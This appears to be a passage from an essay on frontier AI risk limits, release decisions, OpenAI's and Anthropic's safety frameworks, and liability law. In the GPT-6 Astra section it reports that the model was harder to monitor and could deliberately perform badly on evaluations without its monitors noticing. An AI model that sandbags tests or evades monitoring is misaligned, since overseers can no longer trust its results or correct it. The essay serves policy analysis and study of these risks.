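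A limit also has to specify which harms it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. An AI company that sets separate limits for biology, hacking and loss of control should likewise check what they add up to. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to judge the total.

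### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The company would proceed as follows:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from something the model can do to the harm that might result.
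3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and estimates that 20 groups a year would attempt one (both figures are invented). The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. If 200 groups would try, the limit falls to about 0.005 percentage points. The company then has to estimate which test scores correspond to that much help.

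The example also shows the method's weakness, which is that its inputs are hard to estimate. An AI company doesn't know how many groups would try. Intelligence agencies may have a better idea, but they know less about the model. No uplift trial could detect an effect of one in 2,000, since detecting even a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,000 people in each arm. Experts would have to guess, and if three of their guesses were each ten times too low, the final estimate would be 1,000 times too low.

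Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main objection, and conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They still see several advantages. Measuring risks in a common unit can reveal that a company tolerates far more risk from hacking than from biology. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate. A company that has to meet a limit can choose its own methods, so a regulator doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date. Considering likelihood can also justify looser rules. Companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, which may lead them to restrict abilities that hardly anyone is in a position to misuse.

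Some people object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose maker can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. This is a good reason to count only some harms towards the limit, such as large disasters that follow directly from the model's use, but not a reason to have no limit. Others point out that any limit requires a judgement about the value of a life, or about how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, but don't say so. That seems right, and the difficulty of these judgements is a reason to discuss the limit openly.

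The incentive to produce low estimates is harder to deal with. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and an assessor who wants the model released lowers the probability of each by a fifth. The overall estimate falls by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although no single figure looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, or having a regulator check the result. Separate assessors would find it harder to aim for a particular total, but if they all work for the company, they may all estimate too low.

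A safety margin helps with honest errors in risk estimates. If the limit is one in 10,000, a company might require its estimate to be no higher than one in 50,000. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include such a margin to cover weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

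### Green, yellow and red zones for open models

In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort open models into three zones, much as nuclear regulators sort risks:

- Green means that the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered or stripped of safeguards. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and ordinary safety practices.
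- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, restricts it to vetted users, or hosts it while deciding whether to publish the weights.
- Red means that the model has crossed a line the developer set in advance, for instance on biological or cyber threats. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want the developer to weigh these factors together in a single judgement rather than set a separate pass mark for each. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore be acceptable in two years if hospitals and software makers have improved their defences by then.

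An open model should be in a stricter zone than a hosted model with the same abilities, because publication makes it available to every kind of attacker at once, including teams that can remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open model by the greatest capability anyone could get from it through fine-tuning. They also accept that a developer may learn only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, and must then rely on hosting platforms and defenders.

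The zones help organise the decision, but they have no numbers attached, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. For example, Tse and colleagues, three of whom are from Z.ai, cite the release of GLM-5.3 as structured access because security partners evaluated the model before the company published the weights. But unrestricted publication belongs in the green zone, which requires the risk to be acceptable even without safeguards. A two-week delay can move a model from yellow to green only if tests resolve the doubts about it or defenders finish their repairs. The delay was too short for the repairs, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the doubts were justified.

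### One model in four packages

A risk limit is most useful for comparing whole packages of decisions, because access, security, data and safeguards all affect the same total. Here is an example with invented numbers throughout. A company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe. If the unprotected weights were in circulation, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000. Safeguards on a hosted version remove 95% of that. Each year, thieves have a 10% chance of getting the weights if security is weak and a 1% chance if it is strong, and a theft brings back the full risk. For a hosted model,

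yearly risk = risk left by the safeguards + chance of theft × risk from unprotected weights.

| Package | Calculation (in 10,000ths) | Yearly risk | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, weak security | 0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 10 | 1.5 in 10,000 | No |
| Hosted, strong security | 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.6 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Open weights | 10 | 10 in 10,000 | No |
| Open weights, with filtering that removes 95% of the hazard | 0.05 × 10 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Yes |

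(Adding the two terms slightly overstates the risk, since a thief with a copy has no need of the hosted version.)

With weak security, theft alone creates a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the entire limit. Even if the company made its filters perfect, it would have no margin. If it spent the same money on security instead, it would meet the limit with its existing filters.

The filtered open model has the lowest total, but that result depends on a single number. If filtering removes only half of the hazard, the risk is 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Filtering has to remove at least 90% for this package to pass. The company also has to be confident that it does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that filtering removes 95% of the hazard and a 20% chance that it removes half. The expected risk is then

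0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 in 10,000,

which is over the limit. The company would have to be about 89% sure of the better outcome. Few developers could be that sure today, because the detailed experiments used much smaller models and filtering works poorly against hacking. A mistake would also be permanent once the weights were public.

Weak filtering can still be worthwhile when combined with other safeguards. If it halves the hazard and the company hosts the model, the yearly risk is 0.05 × 5 + 0.10 × 5 = 0.75 in 10,000, even with weak security. This brings the first package within the limit, although the same filter is far too weak to justify open release.

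A yearly calculation can also miss risks that build up, because someone who steals the weights can keep using them in later years. Even with strong security, there is about a 5% chance that someone steals the weights within five years. If the model is still as dangerous then and the safeguards are no better, the risk in the sixth year is above the limit. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation for as long as the model could do serious harm.

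### Who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report records what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report records the protections and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

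Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details, and can report suspected violations of the framework. The group may also consult outside experts. None of these people can stop a release, and the individual vetoes that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 apply only to reinforcement learning runs.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends dividing responsibility for risk among three groups, as is common in finance. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, and specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them. A separate internal audit team checks whether these arrangements work and reports directly to the board. It might find, for example, that a release decision relied on tests of an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's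 advisory group doesn't fill this role, because it helps make the decisions that an auditor would examine and sends its recommendations to management. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain undue influence over it, and that its quality depends on the people doing it.

Decisions about internal use are even less visible. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal procedures for them. OpenAI introduced one for GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use.

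Commercial pressure can influence these decisions without anyone arguing that profit matters more than safety. Someone has to judge whether a worrying test result was a fluke, whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether another month of testing would reveal anything. The disadvantage of waiting is easy to see, because a competitor may release first, but nobody can point to the disaster that a delay prevented. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to consider a competitor's likely release alongside the estimated risk. If a company sets a limit in advance, it at least has to notice when it is making an exception.

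### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework set an unusually strict rule for models at the Critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same year, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical models.

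On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. It reported that, in expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

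Because of the threshold, OpenAI monitored Astra more closely and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. On 18 August many jobs were still on hold because they did not yet comply, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of these delays would probably have happened anyway, because the Hugging Face incident had already led OpenAI to tighten its research environment.

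But OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, four days before it confirmed the Critical level. In its defence, the rule required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and by then OpenAI had described many of them, including isolation and constant monitoring. But it wrote those requirements within weeks, for a model it already had and wanted to release, and then judged for itself that it had met them. The updated framework that was supposed to come first was also not ready.

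The evidence for releasing Astra was substantial but incomplete. The model refused 91.5% of requests in attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, which makes good test results less reassuring. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

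None of these figures estimates the chance of catastrophe, so outsiders can't compare the remaining risk with any limit. OpenAI accepted some commercial cost. It restricted the model's most advanced cyber functions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. The threshold made OpenAI take more precautions and delayed the model by some weeks, but it gave outsiders no way to check whether those precautions were enough.

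### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than OpenAI and changed the rule itself, when it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

By Anthropic's account, its security against state hackers was still insufficient in August 2026. If one of its models had been able to dramatically speed up AI research by then, the 2025 policy would have required the company to stop until its security improved, but the new policy would have allowed it to continue.

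Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, which is better than leaving the promise in place and quietly ignoring it, because governments and competitors now know not to rely on the pledge. Anthropic had also long warned in the policy that competition might lead to such a change. But competition was the most predictable reason to abandon a pause, and a pledge that lasts only until competitors refuse to join does little to restrain a company in a race. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next pretraining run shows that it may still stop voluntarily, but it chose the timing and length of the delay itself, and no published threshold required it.

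In both cases, the company that had to obey the limit could also interpret or rewrite it. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, so an aircraft maker that falls behind a competitor can't relax the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set AI risk thresholds, but they want companies to start experimenting with their own.

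## How courts and statutes judge these decisions

A company can set its own limit on risk, but a court may judge that limit if somebody is hurt. Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation, and it covers AI developers without new legislation. Most of it comes from judges' decisions, and in the United States it differs from state to state.

Many of the first suits against chatbot developers concern suicides and killings. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of a teenage boy who killed himself alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps (quoted in Ramakrishnan).

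### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury the law recognises. A developer that guards its model weights badly therefore owes no compensation for negligence if nobody is injured as a result.

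Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board. The law requires a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For one extra precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 4% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, who would then do $2 billion of harm to other people. Limiting outgoing data and staff access would cost $30 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm prevented is

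(0.04 − 0.01) × $2 billion = $60 million.

This is twice the cost, so a company that doesn't take these measures is negligent. A fully isolated network would cost another $50 million and cut the chance of theft from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents only $10 million of expected harm, so the company may do without it. But if a theft would do $20 billion of harm, the isolated network prevents $100 million of expected harm and the law requires it too. The outcome of a lawsuit about security would therefore depend heavily on how dangerous the stolen model was.

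Juries don't normally apply the formula. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They also hear what other companies do. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following the standards helps a company but doesn't guarantee a win, because a whole industry can be careless.

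Choi suggests that AI developers might be better judged as doctors are, by whether they followed an established custom of their profession. He argues that AI practices change fast and that experts disagree about the best ones. The choice of standard could decide a case about stolen weights. If the leading developers all fall short of RAND's SL3, a company whose security matches theirs has followed the custom. Under the ordinary standard, a claimant could point to RAND's list of feasible controls and argue that all these companies have been careless. The ordinary standard seems better for security, at least for the basic measures that experts agree on.

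The table applies the ordinary standard to the main decisions.

| Decision | What an injured person might allege | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | The company trained a model it had no means of containing | Courts are wary of judging whether a company should do something at all |
| Training data | It left in dangerous material that a cheap filter would have removed | Showing that the filter would have prevented this injury |
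| Security | It ignored well-known measures, and a thief used the model | Showing that the attacker used the stolen copy |
| Access | It published the weights, or gave them to a partner it hadn't checked | Holding a company responsible for somebody else's crime |
| Safeguards and guidance | It skipped tests or monitoring that its competitors use | Weighing the useful answers that a stricter safeguard would have blocked |

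The burden of a precaution includes lost usefulness as well as money. A court could reasonably expect a developer to filter out material on biological weapons, since doing so is cheap and seems to do little damage to the model's general knowledge. It could hardly expect the developer to filter out everything useful to hackers, because a model trained without that material would program poorly.

### How carefully, or whether at all

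Economists distinguish the care someone takes in an activity from how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the shop because it is prettier. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but if the driver drove well, hardly any judge would let a jury find the choice of route negligent.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law won't cover the most important decision about frontier AI, which is whether to build or release a model. If a model does harm in ways that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, a claimant can't name a precaution the developer should have taken, other than not building or releasing it.

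Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes hold that a defendant should not have gone ahead. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaks its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, a judge remarked that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had claimed in their defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but found none. A company that said so would be admitting that it released something it couldn't control.

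He seems right about plainly reckless releases. But "too harmful for anyone to use" is a demanding standard, and most frontier models are useful to nearly all their users. Weil's worry still has merit for a model that brings large benefits and a small chance of disaster, especially if the claimant objects to the decision to train it. Courts can refuse to hear a claim that merely making a product was negligent, because of the wider social interests involved.

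### Misuse by other people

A developer may still be responsible when a criminal uses its model to do damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Frontier developers would struggle to argue that it wasn't, since their own safety frameworks describe attackers using models for weapons and hacking. Anyone who publishes a model's weights also knows that people will remove the model's refusals, because thousands of versions without them are already online.

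Foreseeable harm doesn't always lead to liability, however. Some courts have shielded gun makers from suits over shootings the companies could easily have foreseen, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI in the same way. Liability may be easier to establish when a developer's model weights are stolen. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people. Ramakrishnan thinks the same reasoning covers dangerous weights.

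A developer has a better defence when another organisation has changed the model. If a developer carefully chooses a university as a partner, and the university fine-tunes the model so badly that it misdiagnoses a patient, Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, not the developer. A 2025 California law bars a different defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Developers may also have a duty to warn. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the court described a scale of measures from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. A warning helps a hospital that needs to know which filters the developer had switched on during testing, but it doesn't protect the victims of a malicious user. Whether a warning is enough also depends on the form of access. It may be all that the developer of an open model can offer, but a company that only warned users about a hosted model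 might seem careless if it could have repaired or withdrawn the model.

### The argument over strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because few companies develop it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts rarely add new activities to this category, and they tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

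Weil wants strict liability for frontier developers. If a company has to pay for all the harm its model causes, it has a reason to consider whether the model is worth building, as well as how to build it safely. The injured person doesn't have to find out what the company did wrong, which is difficult when nearly all the experts work for the industry or depend on its goodwill. Weil has also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, because a company couldn't pay for the damage after a catastrophe.

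Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. A model that teaches programming unusually well will teach some people who become thieves. If the developer had to compensate every victim, it might stop offering the lessons, even though nearly all the pupils are honest. Similarly, a company might make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

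Weil answers that the government should subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the model treats any particular question. The company would collect the subsidy and still gain by having the model refuse questions about doses. This reply is convincing for everyday uses but weaker for a narrow rule covering, say, the ability to design new pathogens, which few customers need. Ramakrishnan objects to the narrow rule too, because he doubts that courts can draw a clear line between dangerous abilities and ordinary ones. Drawing that line is a real problem for hacking, where finding a flaw and exploiting it are closely related, but less of a problem for pathogens.

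Choi argues that strict liability encourages a company to use what it knows about preventing harm, but that if developers don't know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, the rule only discourages them from releasing models. He accepts that people who think AI isn't ready for the public should prefer strict liability for that reason.

### Gaps in products liability

Products liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Some of its rules apply regardless of fault, while others closely resemble negligence. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was a product, but the question remains open in most states.

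Even if every court agreed, Ramakrishnan points out, the rules apply only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product commercially. They would miss several of the decisions that matter most:

- Storage: a thief steals a badly guarded model. The company never distributed it.
- Transfer: somebody intercepts the weights on their way to a government laboratory for testing.
- Open release: the company publishes the weights with no commercial motive. If it hoped to profit indirectly, products liability might apply.
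- Private access: the company lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester is secure.
- Internal use: a model that only the company's staff use gets out and damages someone else's systems.

Negligence can cover all five. Weil notes the same gaps but treats them as a reason for strict liability outside products law. Courts could instead interpret "distribution" more broadly, but everyone in the chain of distribution is normally liable for a defect, so a hobbyist who put a free open model into an app could be liable for faults in the model's training.

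Under products liability, a jury also considers the design of the finished product, but a developer's mistake may lie elsewhere, such as in having too few people review suspicious accounts. Judging a product by what its consumers expect can also mislead a court. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker over a bomb made from its product, because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People hurt by a misused model are often not its users either.

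Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps breaking into a company's database and destroys nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on finding out what happened. He thinks tort law offers no remedy. Hugging Face could be in this position if its losses from the July break-in were mainly the cost of investigating. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a new duty for such cases, based on what the law would forbid a human to do. This would extend negligence to more kinds of harm, but the developer would still have to be at fault. He also proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury may find the developer negligent without further proof of carelessness. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability.

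### Proving the cause

The claimant has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she has to show that the test would probably have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace causes through a model's weights.

Suppose the missing test would have prevented four out of every ten injuries. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that it would have prevented hers. If the court requires more than 50%, all ten lose, and the company pays nothing for the four injuries its carelessness caused. Courts sometimes relax the rule. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. All ten victims might then win, and the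 company would also pay for the six injuries the test would not have prevented.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A hosted model's developer may have logs showing who asked for what, but there are usually no such logs with open weights. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a perverse reason to release open weights, the riskier option. Under negligence, it also has to consider that a jury may find the release itself careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

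### Disasters a company can't pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer worth $5 billion that must choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The first four columns below use his invented figures or follow directly from them. The last column adds the programme's cost to the company's own expected loss under strict liability.

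| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Company's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about money chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a reason to do better, because it can escape liability by being careful. This incentive works for the advanced programme if courts accept that programme as reasonable care. The company then pays $50 million for the programme and nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise pay.

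The Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But the company would pay $200 million if it took that care and only $60 million, on average, if it didn't. Even a perfectly accurate court couldn't get it to adopt the programme, because the company has too little to lose. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing ruin after one disaster may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive.

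### Reasons not to look

A developer that suspects its model can help people make weapons may have a legal reason not to investigate. If it investigates and finds that the model can, its report may later be evidence to a jury that it knew, which could bring punitive damages on top of compensation. If it never investigates, there is less evidence against it. Careful testing is also evidence of reasonable care, so liability can encourage testing too, but Ramakrishnan considers the disincentive especially serious for AI because the public depends on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability wouldn't remove the disincentive, because evidence that a model can do harm helps a claimant prove causation under both strict liability and negligence.

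He suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra if it causes harm after failing to look for the risk, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. These measures would help, but they depend on someone suing successfully afterwards. He concludes that the law has to require developers to investigate risks beforehand and give independent people the power to check.

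### What the statutes require

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) take steps in this direction. The table summarises their main provisions.

| | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
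| Risk | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it | Describe in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
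| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, and follow the rules on copyright and data disclosure described earlier. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must still test the model. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it can't recall copies of open weights that people already have.

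SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an old model. It also covers internal use, where products liability has a gap. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Ramakrishnan notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight if a person's doing the same thing would be murder, extortion or theft.

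SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how much security it needs and how much risk is acceptable. The law requires the developer to follow its own framework, which would otherwise be a voluntary promise. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would have been lawful under this rule. Theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so the duty to report it begins only after someone has been harmed.

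New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

These fines are small for companies with billions in revenue, but a company that breaks a safety statute can also lose a lawsuit because of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Unless the legislature decides otherwise, obeying the statute doesn't prove that the company was careful.

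Federal policy could unsettle the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order can't itself repeal them. Ramakrishnan also describes two proposals in Congress. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on products liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. As worded, the duty protects users, but a stolen or misused frontier model could also hurt many people who have never used it.
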